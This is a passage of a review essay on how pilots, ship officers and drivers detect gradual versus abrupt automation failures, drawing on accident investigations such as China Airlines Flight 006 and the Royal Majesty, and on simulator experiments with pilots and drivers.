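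| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the wheel moved by 16 degrees while the bank changed by only about one degree. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The direction of the bank was also misleading, because the aircraft leaned slightly to the left, away from the dead engine, until 15 seconds after the autopilot had reached the limit of its authority. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes, which the NTSB considered almost imperceptible.

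The roll accelerated once the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft rolled about 3 degrees in the next 15 seconds, and 41 degrees in the 17 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Woods and Branlat call this pattern decompensation. At 10:13:43 the aircraft was still nearly level, and someone who checked the wheel then would have had about 45 seconds before the bank passed 20 degrees.

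After reaching its limit, the autopilot stayed engaged for another 67 seconds, applying nearly all the correction it could, until the captain deliberately disconnected it. The airspeed had been falling since the engine stopped, so at about 10:14:30 the captain had taken the autopilot out of the mode that was holding the altitude and used it to lower the nose. The aircraft kept slowing down, so the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand.

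Disconnecting the autopilot removed the leftward correction just when the aircraft needed more of it. The control wheel returned to the centre within three or four seconds. Ten seconds after the disconnection, it was turned 59 degrees to the right, which would have steepened the roll. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain could see the horizon once the aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet, and stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. The dive tore away parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

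The captain was experienced and was watching the instruments, but the NTSB concluded that he had become fixed on the airspeed indicator and stopped scanning the others, including the attitude indicator right next to it, which showed the bank. The first officer, who had been on the radio, looked up and saw the aircraft banked "slightly" to the right. The bank was already 23 degrees by 10:14:33, and it reached 64 degrees as the captain disconnected the autopilot. Both pilots then saw their attitude indicators swing round and believed the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the pilots were disoriented.

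Detection time is again ambiguous. The crew noticed the engine fault in less than a minute and a half, but the captain did not recognise the dangerous bank until about 50 seconds after the aircraft had passed through wings level, and even then he misjudged it. By then the deviation was already very large. The remaining margin was large only because the aircraft was so high. It lost about 31,000 feet in the descent, more than fifteen times the height available to Flight 401.

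The control wheel would have been the best place to see the problem developing. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot on were to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and then disconnect the autopilot. This would have removed most of the autopilot's correction before anyone had to take over. The wheel was in easy view and indicated how much the autopilot was correcting, but it was not part of the captain's normal instrument scan. The crew in Norman's fuel-leak case also had a visible cue that they were not in the habit of checking.

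The NTSB argued that a captain flying by hand would probably have noticed the growing imbalance, because the captain would have had to correct for it. That is plausible for this kind of fault, but the experiments Gawron reviewed gave conflicting results on whether manual control helps people detect faults in general.

### A position check that shared the error

Both flights went wrong within a few minutes, but the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was off course for about a day and a half before it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995. It had left Bermuda for Boston the previous day. When it ran aground, it was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt.

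The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna began to come loose. The signal briefly returned and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. Without it, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It did not account for the wind and sea that were pushing the ship west-southwest.

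According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high. The letters stayed there until after the grounding. The officers on watch knew what they meant, and every hour they read the ship's coordinates from the same receiver to plot them on a chart. Yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters during the voyage.

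As on Flight 401, an abrupt change of mode had a gradual effect. The error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour over the roughly 33.5 hours from the first loss of signal to the grounding, a small fraction of the ship's average speed of almost 19 knots.

The bridge had an alarm for bad position data, but it could not detect this fault. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and compared it with the receiver's position. A loud alarm would sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor. They stayed almost identical as the ship drifted away from both, so the autopilot was checking the receiver against a moving baseline with almost the same error.

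A comparison with the ship's true position would have exposed the drift quickly. At the average rate, the error would have passed 200 metres in about 13 minutes. The ship carried an independent source, a Loran-C receiver, which calculated positions from land-based radio stations. Near Bermuda, the officers expected Loran-C and GPS to disagree by up to a mile, so a cautious officer might have ignored the first two hours of drift. After that, the gap should have become steadily harder to dismiss.

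The chief officer testified to comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the grounding and finding them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the GPS position would have been off by about 14 miles by then. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

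The officers' other checks had the same weakness as the alarm because they all depended on the same bad data. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. So when the captain visited the bridge to check their progress, the chart and the electronic map both showed the ship on its route.

As the ship approached the coast, the crew could begin to check its position against physical landmarks. By this time the error was so large that it should have been obvious, but the first landmark seemed to confirm the wrong position. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been. Glare from the setting sun prevented a visual check. The NTSB thought the target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that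 happened to appear at the expected time and place. The chief officer told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain otherwise. The second officer later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing more. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and five minutes later it was aground. The captain did not discover until then that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles.

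The ship's depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at zero, the setting the crew used in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously.

The error's slow growth only partly explains why the officers missed it. By the last evening they were facing large and fairly sudden discrepancies, and they explained those away too. The slow drift had given them more than a day of apparently consistent positions, on top of several years in which the GPS had usually been right. When the buoy was missing and strange lights appeared, the second officer had a convincing electronic map to weigh against these signs.

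Earlier GPS failures may also have misled the crew. When the signal had dropped out on previous voyages, the electronic map had often jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had learned to recognise a failure by these abrupt effects. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to rely on the backup alarm instead of checking the receiver's display, a pattern that the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had called "primary/backup inversion" in 1980.

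The two manufacturers had also made different assumptions about what the receiver would do. In dead-reckoning mode, the receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark. The autopilot's designers had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite position to send blank data or stop transmitting. Either would have made the autopilot switch to its own estimate and display the change prominently on the bridge. As a result, the autopilot did not detect the failure, and the crew had almost no indication of it.

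### An abrupt failure that the crew misunderstood

Crews can also fail to recover from failures that they notice immediately, which suggests that slowness is not the main obstacle to recovery. Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings became unreliable, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure it. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a warning light and a loud alarm. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost at once. The recording ends less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

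According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the crew noticed that the autopilot had disconnected rather than the loss of airspeed data that caused it. The disconnection alarm was far more noticeable than the change in the speed readings. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". The observation was quick and largely correct, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

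By then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and lost speed. The other pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. At 02:10:51 a stall warning began, indicating that the wings were close to losing lift. It sounded for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and began to fall at about 10,000 feet a minute.

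Meanwhile, the original fault had largely cleared up. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again soon after the stall warning began. The lasting danger came from the crew's response to an abrupt, brief failure of the automation.

The BEA suggests several reasons why the pilots might not have recognised the stall. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, and some of that pilot's actions, such as reducing thrust, are consistent with this. An altitude alert had also been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, long enough that it may have made a more important warning harder to hear. The alert used the same kind of chord as the chime on Flight 401, which was so short that nobody responded to it.

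The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped when the airflow was so abnormal that the aircraft's systems rejected the speed readings. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Someone who judged each action by whether the warning stopped would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning first stopped, and the BEA thought the intermittent warning made the situation harder to understand.

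Flight 447 shows that detecting a failure quickly does not guarantee recovery, even when the deviation is small and the crew has minutes left. It is less useful as a contrast with the slow failures, because it combined an abrupt problem with a more gradual one. The crew immediately noticed the loss of the autopilot but never identified the loss of speed, which developed over about 45 seconds and led to the stall. Its slowness could explain why they missed it, but stress, a heavy workload and competing alarms could explain it equally well.

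### The limits of accident evidence

These cases show that trained people can miss a slow failure until it is too late, even when their instruments display it. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether it is more common with slow failures than with fast ones.

One reason is that slow failures caught in time rarely lead to a report. Flight 006's aircraft had lost thrust on the same engine, also at high altitude, on two flights in the previous four days. Both times the crew descended, restarted the engine and carried on. The NTSB found these incidents in the aircraft's logbook because it was investigating the accident. The entries recorded the engine fault and the restart, but not how soon the pilots had noticed the autopilot's correction. Similarly, Norman's fuel-leak case is known only because the crew chose to report it.

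Accident investigations leave out the failures that crews handled successfully, which can distort comparisons between gradual and abrupt failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that an airline's crews face 1,000 gradual failures and 100 abrupt ones. They miss 1 per cent of the gradual failures and 5 per cent of the abrupt ones, and every miss causes an accident. Investigators would then have ten accidents from gradual failures and five from abrupt ones. Gradual failures would look twice as dangerous, although each one was only one-fifth as likely to end in an accident. The real bias could run in either direction, and nobody can correct for it without knowing how many failures of each kind crews handled successfully.

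Both crews were also distracted, so it is impossible to say how quickly they would have noticed the same slow change on a quiet flight. In its statements of probable cause for Flights 401 and 006, the NTSB cited both preoccupation with a malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments. On Flight 401, the landing gear light had nothing to do with the altitude, except that dealing with it may have led the captain to push the wheel. On Flight 006, the failed engine caused both the roll and the falling airspeed that drew the captain's attention away from the roll. When the failure itself causes the distraction, the two would be hard to separate even in an experiment.

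The *Royal Majesty* case is some evidence that slow errors can persist even when no emergency distracts the crew. The weather was good, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, and several officers had many quiet hours to compare the two navigation systems. But the ship also had an alarm that could not work, a poorly designed display and an officer who gave the captain false information. The slowness of the drift was only one of several differences between this failure and those the crew had noticed before.

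Knowing the outcome also makes the cues look plainer than they were. For Flight 006, the NTSB produced a computer animation showing the aircraft from 300 feet behind, alongside the position of the control wheel. The growing correction and the start of the roll would be easy to follow in that view, but nobody on board had it. An investigator listening to Flight 401's voice recording knows that the chime matters and when it will sound. The crew were discussing a light fitting when it sounded and may not have heard it.

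The controller's 900-foot reading is perhaps the clearest example. It was correct and appeared about 35 seconds before the crash. But the controller had seen false readings before, and could not know that this one was correct without waiting for another sweep or asking a more direct question. The NTSB wrote that everyone in the air traffic system is responsible for alerting others to apparent hazards, which is reasonable advice but applies only if the hazard was apparent at the time.

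Investigators also have to infer what people noticed and when. A flight recorder can time the movement of a control wheel to the second, but the moment when a pilot first felt that something was wrong is much less certain. On Flight 401, investigators had a voice recording and detailed flight data but still could not establish who had reduced the power or why. Flight 006's voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and ran until after the landing, so it recorded over the upset. The account of what that crew saw comes from interviews with people who were mistaken about important facts. They believed their attitude indicators had failed, and the flight engineer thought all four engines had stopped.

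Investigators can reduce some of these problems by studying crews who had the same failure and survived. The BEA did this for Flight 447 by examining other losses of airspeed data in cruise. It found that crews tended not to perform the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it was surprising and irrelevant. If the investigators had studied only the accident, both responses might have looked like errors unique to its crew. Because other crews responded the same way and landed safely, these responses alone cannot explain why Flight 447 crashed.

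## Experiments with pilots in flight simulators

In simulator experiments, researchers can count the pilots who coped with a failure as well as those who did not, which accident investigators seldom can. But most of the experiments described here were designed for other purposes, such as finding out how much warning a cockpit should give, so they may not allow a fair comparison between slow and fast failures.

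### Autopilot malfunctions at different speeds

Beringer and Harris set up their simulator as a Piper Malibu, a light aircraft. Their first study had 29 pilots and their second had 24, some of whom had also flown in the first study nine months earlier. To keep the malfunctions unexpected, the researchers told the pilots that the research was about the routine use of autopilots. The pilots flew a round trip near Oklahoma City, mostly on autopilot, while talking to air traffic control and looking out for other aircraft. Each pilot experienced four malfunctions, 13 to 15 minutes apart.

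| Study and failure | Speed | Measure | Mean (seconds) | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Roll servo | 6° a second | Immediate disconnection (18 pilots) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.7–11.8 |
| 1: Roll sensor | 1° a second | Immediate disconnection (16 pilots) | 11.7 | 11.5 | 4.5–21.2 |
| 1: Pitch sensor, nose up | 0.2° a second | Immediate disconnection (12 pilots) | 17.7 | 17.4 | 6.5–31.5 |
| 1: Trim runaway, nose up | Masked at first | First action | 10.5 | 6.9 | 0.2–39.2 |
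| 2: Roll servo runaway | 12–15° a second | First response | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1–4.9 |
| 2: Pitch sensor, nose down | 0.2° a second | First response | 16.6 | 12.5 | 0.3–73.7 |
| 2: Attitude indicator | Slow drift | First diagnosis | 48.8 | 34.8 | 12.7–263 |
| 2: Trim runaway, nose down | Masked at first | First action | 12.2 | 6.1 | Not given |

In the first study, pilots took longer to disconnect the autopilot when the failure was slower. The two roll failures give the best comparison because they affected the same axis. At disconnection, the aircraft had banked roughly 35 degrees in the faster roll and 12 degrees in the slower one. The slower roll would have taken 35 seconds to reach 35 degrees, but the slowest of the 16 pilots who disconnected immediately took 21 seconds.

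Those angles are rough estimates because they assume steady rates. The longest immediate disconnection in the faster roll, at 11.8 seconds, would imply a bank of 71 degrees, but only one recovery in the whole study exceeded 60 degrees. The two failures also occurred in different phases of flight, the faster one in level flight and the slower one in a descent.

The comparison also leaves out pilots who overrode the autopilot before disconnecting it, so the remaining group was smaller and perhaps less typical when failures were slower. Pilots who overrode the autopilot took an average of 26 seconds to disconnect it in the faster roll and 37 seconds in the slower one. When asked how they dealt with malfunctions, 11 pilots favoured disconnecting at once or following a similar procedure, five preferred to fly through the problem while diagnosing it, and seven said it depended on the malfunction.

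In the slower roll, the pilots who overrode the autopilot reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and instrument practice as those who disconnected it immediately, and they included four of the five FAA pilots, so waiting was not a sign of poor training. Pilots who had experienced a real autopilot failure more recently, however, tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions.

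The second study timed the pilots' first response separately from the disconnection, which helps to distinguish slow detection from a delay in acting after detection. For the runaway roll servo, the mean time was 3.2 seconds to the first response and 7.3 seconds to the disconnection. For the pitch drift, the means were 16.6 and 24.8 seconds. Disconnection therefore took 17.5 seconds longer for the pitch drift, and 13.4 of those seconds came before the first response. Most of the extra delay seems to come from slower detection, although the two failures affected different axes.

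A pilot's first response may not mark the moment of detection. The quickest recorded response to the pitch drift came after a third of a second, when the nose had moved by less than a tenth of a degree, so that pilot was almost certainly not reacting to the drift. The 48.8 seconds for the attitude indicator overstates the detection time, because on average pilots had levelled the wings well before they offered a diagnosis.

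The attitude indicator failure is the main evidence here that a slow failure can do more harm than a fast one.

| Failure in study 2 | Attitude indicator | Average largest deviation | Average height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll servo runaway | Correct | 38° of bank | 96 feet |
| Pitch sensor drift | Correct | 2° of pitch | 58 feet |
| Attitude indicator drift | Wrong | 48° of bank | 292 feet |

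The last failure corrupted the attitude indicator, the instrument pilots would normally use to check their bank. In the other slow failures in both studies, the indicator continued to show the true attitude. Beringer and Harris acknowledge that this was unrealistic for a sensor failure and probably shortened the detection times. When the indicator drifted, a faint horizon between the cloud layers was one of the few cues that contradicted it.

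This fits the theory of a moving baseline. Pilots with a correct reference caught slow failures at small deviations, while those whose reference drifted with the failure did not. One malfunction cannot prove the theory, and something else may have added to the bank. The indicator stopped drifting at an error of 25 to 30 degrees, so an autopilot following it exactly would have banked no further than that. Some pilots may have increased the bank by steering by the false display.

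The trim runaways show that detection time can be a poor predictor of the outcome. In this failure, a motor keeps moving the trim tab, a small surface on the elevator, and at first the autopilot masks the effect by pushing the elevator the other way. Pilots could stop the motor temporarily by holding down the disconnect button, but they had to pull a circuit breaker to fix the problem. The motor trimmed the nose up in the first study and down in the second. Pilots first acted after a median of 6.9 seconds in the first study and 6.1 seconds in the second, but they pulled the breaker after a median of 23.5 and 16.1 seconds, respectively.

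The pilots in the second study were therefore slightly quicker, but 13 of the 24 lost the aircraft because a nose-down runaway left much less margin. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft was about to hit the ground or had exceeded its speed limit. In the first study, they had to rescue only one pilot across all four malfunctions.

Half of the pilots in the second study heard a warning tone during the trim runaway. Seven of them lost the aircraft, compared with six of those who heard no tone, and the tone did not noticeably speed up the first response. With about a dozen pilots in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The tone also addressed only part of the problem, since pilots still had to know what to do. In the first study, only three pilots made the best response, which was to hold the button down and then pull the breaker.

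### Failures that showed nothing

The slow failures in Beringer and Harris's studies moved the aircraft. Vreuls and colleagues compared softovers, in which the autopilot slowly moved the controls, with passive failures, which caused no immediate movement. Across all three levels of warning, pilots failed to notice 39 of 216 passive failures within 30 seconds, compared with 5 of 216 softovers.

| Warning | Passive failures missed, of 72 | Softovers missed, of 72 | Wrong responses to passive failures | False reports of passive failures |
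|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flags only | 21 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Flags and caution light | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Flags, light and panel naming the failed axis | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gawron notes that the caution light reduced missed passive failures from 21 to 16, but Vreuls and colleagues concluded that the light alone brought no meaningful improvement. Wrong responses and false reports also rose slightly, and the researchers suspected that pilots were guessing more. In terms of detection theory, the light may have lowered the pilots' threshold for reporting a failure without giving them better evidence, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

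The panel worked much better than the caution light. It lit a red switch for the failed axis, and pressing that switch disconnected the axis. The researchers thought pilots read the lit switch as a command to "push me". The caution light only warned them that something was wrong, and they then had to find the problem themselves.

Without these warnings, pilots responded to a pitch failure after the aircraft's pitch had changed by an average of only about 0.6 degrees and its vertical speed by 62 feet a minute. The researchers doubted that either change was enough to alert a pilot. They concluded that pilots probably combined small errors from several instruments, and that different pilots used different combinations. One pilot described waiting until a discrepancy was too large to be a mismatch between the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows pilots which way to steer.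 This is much like the accumulation of evidence in Gai and Curry's model.

Which roll failure had the larger deviation at detection depended on whether deviation was measured in bank or position. When pilots responded to a softover, the bank had changed by about 9 degrees, compared with about 3 for a passive failure. But the aircraft had moved only about 15 feet further from the runway's centreline, compared with 30 for a passive failure, because pilots responded to softovers sooner. Close to the ground, either kind of deviation could matter more. Beringer and Harris measured bank and height but not position, so their comparison of slow and fast rolls leaves out how far the aircraft moved off course.

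Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots notice a slow movement of the aircraft more easily than an autopilot that has stopped responding. They did not include an autopilot failure that moved the aircraft violently, so their results cannot show whether pilots notice abrupt failures sooner than gradual ones.

### Gradual failures by hand and on autopilot

In the more recent *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, researchers at Delft University of Technology gave 20 airline pilots two failures that developed gradually. They used a motion simulator with the controls of a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot faced each failure once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, and these flights were mixed with four others. The researchers told the pilots that the experiment was testing the simulator's realism and asked them to call out anything unusual.

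In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice gradually made the elevator less effective and raised the nose. The autopilot compensated for both failures, but it also moved the control column, so the pilot could see its corrections. The standard deviations in the table come from the master's thesis on the experiment.

| Failure | Flown by | Mean detection time (seconds) | Standard deviation | Range | Most common first cue |
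|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Autopilot | 20.4 | 9.2 | 9–39 | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) |
| Engine | Hand | 20.8 | 7.6 | 8–42 | Motion of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 | 15.0 | 52–95 | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | Hand | 69.8 | 15.1 | 37–92 | Need to keep correcting a rising nose (20 of 20) |

The researchers had expected pilots to notice gradual problems sooner when flying by hand. Detection times for the engine failure were practically the same either way. Pilots flying by hand noticed icing about eight seconds sooner on average, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The difference was larger for very late detections, with eight pilots on autopilot noticing the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

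The engine failure left pilots much more time than the icing did. If the autopilot stayed on and the pilot did nothing, the engine failure would have put the aircraft into a spin after 72 seconds, so the average pilot had more than 50 seconds left. The icing pushed the control column to its forward limit after 92 seconds, which left the average pilot about 14 seconds. Both failures were gradual, but the engine failure appeared on a gauge within seconds, while no display showed the icing.

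Pilots flying with the autopilot engaged often missed its corrections, even when they were touching the controls. During the engine failure, the autopilot turned the control column up to 30 degrees to the right. More than half of the pilots had their hands on the column, but none named its movement as their first cue to the failure. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 overlooked the same cue.

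During the icing, however, the column was often the only early cue, and touching it seemed to help. The 13 pilots with their hands on it noticed the problem 23 seconds earlier on average than the other 7. Two of the 13 first noticed it at the stall, compared with 6 of the other 7. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may simply have been more attentive.

In terms of detection theory, an autopilot hides part of the signal but also removes much of the noise, which may make some faults easier to spot. In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the thesis behind the experiment, van den Eijkel (2023) quotes one pilot as saying that everything was "hyper-stable, but still there was some forward autopilot input, which was weird".

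Pilots who see the correction may still misunderstand it. In the icing scenario, only six pilots suggested ice as a cause, while others thought of a jammed elevator or shifting cargo. Van den Eijkel also describes the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 near Jakarta in 2021. Uneven engine thrust overcame the autopilot and rolled the aircraft slowly to the left while the controls were turned fully to the right. When an alert warned of excessive bank, the crew apparently took the position of the controls to mean that the aircraft was banking right. The pilot flying steered further left, and the aircraft rolled over into a dive, killing everyone on board.

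### Whether flying by hand helps

The Delft result is a recent contribution to an old dispute over whether people notice failures better while controlling a system or while monitoring it. Pilots should perhaps fly by hand more often if controlling is better, but if monitoring is better, automation has an advantage beyond saving work.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, give arguments for and against the idea that people detect failures better when they are controlling the system. People in control can feel what their hands are doing as well as see the display. They also know what they have just asked the system to do, so they have a firmer idea of how it should respond. But controlling takes attention that they could otherwise use to look for failures.

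People controlling a system by hand may also adapt to a failure without realising it. If they adapt completely, the display looks normal again and the only evidence of the failure is the change in their own movements. Wickens and Kessel cite research suggesting that people are less sensitive to feedback from their movements than to what they see, particularly when the two conflict. Human control can therefore mask a fault much as an autopilot can. The Delft pilots who flew by hand until the aircraft stalled seem to have masked the fault in this way.

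Wickens and Kessel had five student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watch a simulated autopilot do it. From time to time, the computer abruptly changed how the cursor responded to the controls, making it harder to steer. The students had six seconds to report each change.

The five students were much faster when they were in control, but they also missed more changes. On average, they caught about 48 per cent of the changes when controlling and 69 per cent when monitoring. They raised slightly fewer false alarms when controlling, so they were only a little less accurate on a measure that combined hits and false alarms. Part of the apparent advantage of control therefore came from deciding more quickly but less accurately.

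In a second experiment, reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens assigned separate groups of students to control or monitor the same kind of task, so that no student practiced both. This time, the controllers were both faster and more accurate, and their lead on a combined score was about five times as large as in the first experiment.

The groups then continued with the monitoring task or switched roles. Students who had practised controlling became better monitors than students who were new to the task. Extra practice at monitoring did not produce this improvement, and monitoring experience helped new controllers only briefly on the first day, if at all. If the same is true of pilots, those who rarely fly by hand may gradually become worse at supervising an autopilot. However, the experiment tested students tracking a cursor, so applying its results to pilots is quite speculative.

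Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in a more realistic task. According to Gawron, they had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings with no visibility. The pilots controlled both axes, one axis or neither, in varying wind. They took longer to notice a failure in an axis they were controlling themselves, and they never missed one in an axis under automatic control.

Vreuls and colleagues had already found something similar with failures of the pilots' instruments. Pilots missed 2 of 216 such failures while monitoring the full autopilot, 24 of 216 while controlling pitch by hand and 34 of 216 while controlling roll by hand. The comparison is not entirely fair, because pilots took over an axis only after an autopilot failure. The instrument failure was therefore usually their second problem within about a minute, and they may still have been dealing with the first.

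The experiments also tested different kinds of failure. In Wickens and Kessel's task, the system began to respond differently to the controls, which the person operating them could feel. Ephrath's failures pushed the aircraft off its path, which a person monitoring the flight could see as well as the person flying. Wickens and Kessel report that Ephrath attributed much of the difference in results to the extra workload of flying. Workload may not explain all of it, since Gawron notes that detection times in Ephrath and Curry's experiment did not rise steadily with workload.

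In 1981, the engineer William Rouse proposed an explanation for the conflicting results that Gawron considers plausible. He argued that controlling a system helps people detect a failure when it gives them cues that directly reveal the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, it only adds work. The tracking experiments met both conditions, but landing a large aircraft in zero visibility probably met neither.

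The Delft results are broadly consistent with this. Flying by hand seemed to help pilots detect icing, which they could feel but not read on a display. It made no difference to detecting the engine failure, which pilots who were only monitoring could see on a gauge. But Rouse's account is hard to refute unless someone decides in advance how much workload is too much. A stronger test would repeat the icing scenario in heavy turbulence or with a demanding second task. If Rouse is right, the advantage of hand-flying should shrink or reverse.

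The simulator evidence only partly supports the NTSB's view that hand-flying would probably have alerted the captain of Flight 006. The Delft pilots noticed ice through the corrections they had to make. But a slower failure gives a pilot more time to adapt without thinking about it, which is one reason to expect hand-flying to help less with slower failures. None of these experiments tested this by varying the speed of a failure.

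### How far the simulator results reach

The simulator experiments support the claim that pilots take longer to notice slower failures, at least when the failures are otherwise similar, but not the general claim that the aircraft has strayed further by then. In Beringer and Harris's two roll failures and Gai and Curry's automatic landings, the aircraft had strayed less when pilots noticed the slower failure. The drifting attitude indicator is an important exception, which suggests that a slow failure is more dangerous when it also corrupts the pilot's reference.

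The exact times are less trustworthy because the pilots had reason to be alert. Vreuls and colleagues had their pilots practise every type of failure before the recorded approaches. The Delft pilots knew that the researchers were interested in anything unusual, and three of them recognised a failure the second time it appeared. Beringer and Harris concealed their purpose, but pilots who have had two malfunctions in half an hour will probably expect another.

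Expecting a failure may distort pilots' detection times more than it distorts the comparison between slow failures. For an ideal observer of a steadily growing fault, detection time is proportional to the cube root of the threshold, so doubling the threshold would lengthen detection times by about 26 per cent whether the fault grew quickly or slowly. Real pilots who expect nothing to go wrong may also stop looking at an instrument for minutes at a time, which the formula does not account for. During that time a slow failure could continue to grow, although a fast one could still attract attention by jolting the aircraft.

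Beringer and Harris's simulator could not reproduce that jolt because it did not move. They expected that real motion might shorten responses to the obvious failures but have little effect on responses to the subtle ones. The difference in detection time between fast and slow failures could therefore be larger in a real aircraft than they measured. The Delft simulator did move, but the experiment there included no abrupt failure for comparison.

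## Experiments with drivers when automated steering or braking fails

A pilot supervising automation may have several minutes to detect and diagnose a problem, while a driver has seconds, as the researcher Ben Morrison points out in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*. Because failures on the road happen so quickly, researchers can give each driver dozens in an hour and vary their severity systematically.

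### Steering faults of different severity

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, asked 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds to supervise a simulated car as it drove itself round a bend at about 18 miles an hour. In every 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant bias without warning. The bias phased in over half a second and then carried the car steadily further from its path, towards one edge of a road 3 metres wide. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The most severe of the four standard failures made the car go straight on, while the mildest turned it off course by only 0.3 degrees a second. The researchers mixed these four with 24 other failures to make them harder to predict.

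Time to lane crossing is the time a car would take to reach the edge of its lane if nobody intervened. Its value at the moment of failure measures the failure's severity, because the driver has only that long to respond, and its value at takeover measures the remaining margin. The car kept to the same faulty course between those two moments, so the first value minus the second is the driver's reaction time. For example, a driver who had 4.7 seconds at the failure and 2.0 seconds at takeover took 2.7 seconds to react.

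Each extra second available at the failure added about 0.64 seconds to the participants' reaction time and 0.36 seconds to the margin. The average margin was about 0.33 + 0.36*F* seconds, where *F* is the time to lane crossing at the failure. Each extra second would have added a full second to the margin if drivers always reacted equally fast, and nothing if they always waited until the car was a certain time from the edge.

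The table applies the fitted equations to the four standard failures. The spread is the standard deviation of a typical driver's responses across trials. The last column gives rough estimates based on the car's speed and the size of the bias.

| Time to lane crossing at failure (seconds) | Bias (degrees a second) | Average reaction time (seconds) | Average margin at takeover (seconds) | Spread (seconds) | Sideways drift at takeover (metres) |
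|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 5.73 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4.68 | 1.20 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 7.12 | 0.52 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9.55 | 0.30 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Drivers responded to milder failures more slowly and less consistently, but had more time left when they responded. Most of the variation was between trials with the same driver rather than between drivers, so a driver who is quick on average may still respond slowly to a particular failure.

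As with Vreuls and colleagues' roll failures, whether the car strayed further in slower failures depends on the measure. By takeover, the car had drifted about twice as far sideways in the mildest standard failure as in the most severe, but it was moving sideways only about a third as fast. These results support the claim that slow failures stray further in position, but not the claim that they leave less room to recover, if room is measured as time.

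The drivers may have been accumulating evidence, but part of the delay may have been deliberate. They were told to keep the car within the road edges, not to report a fault as soon as possible, so a driver who noticed a gentle drift had no reason to hurry.

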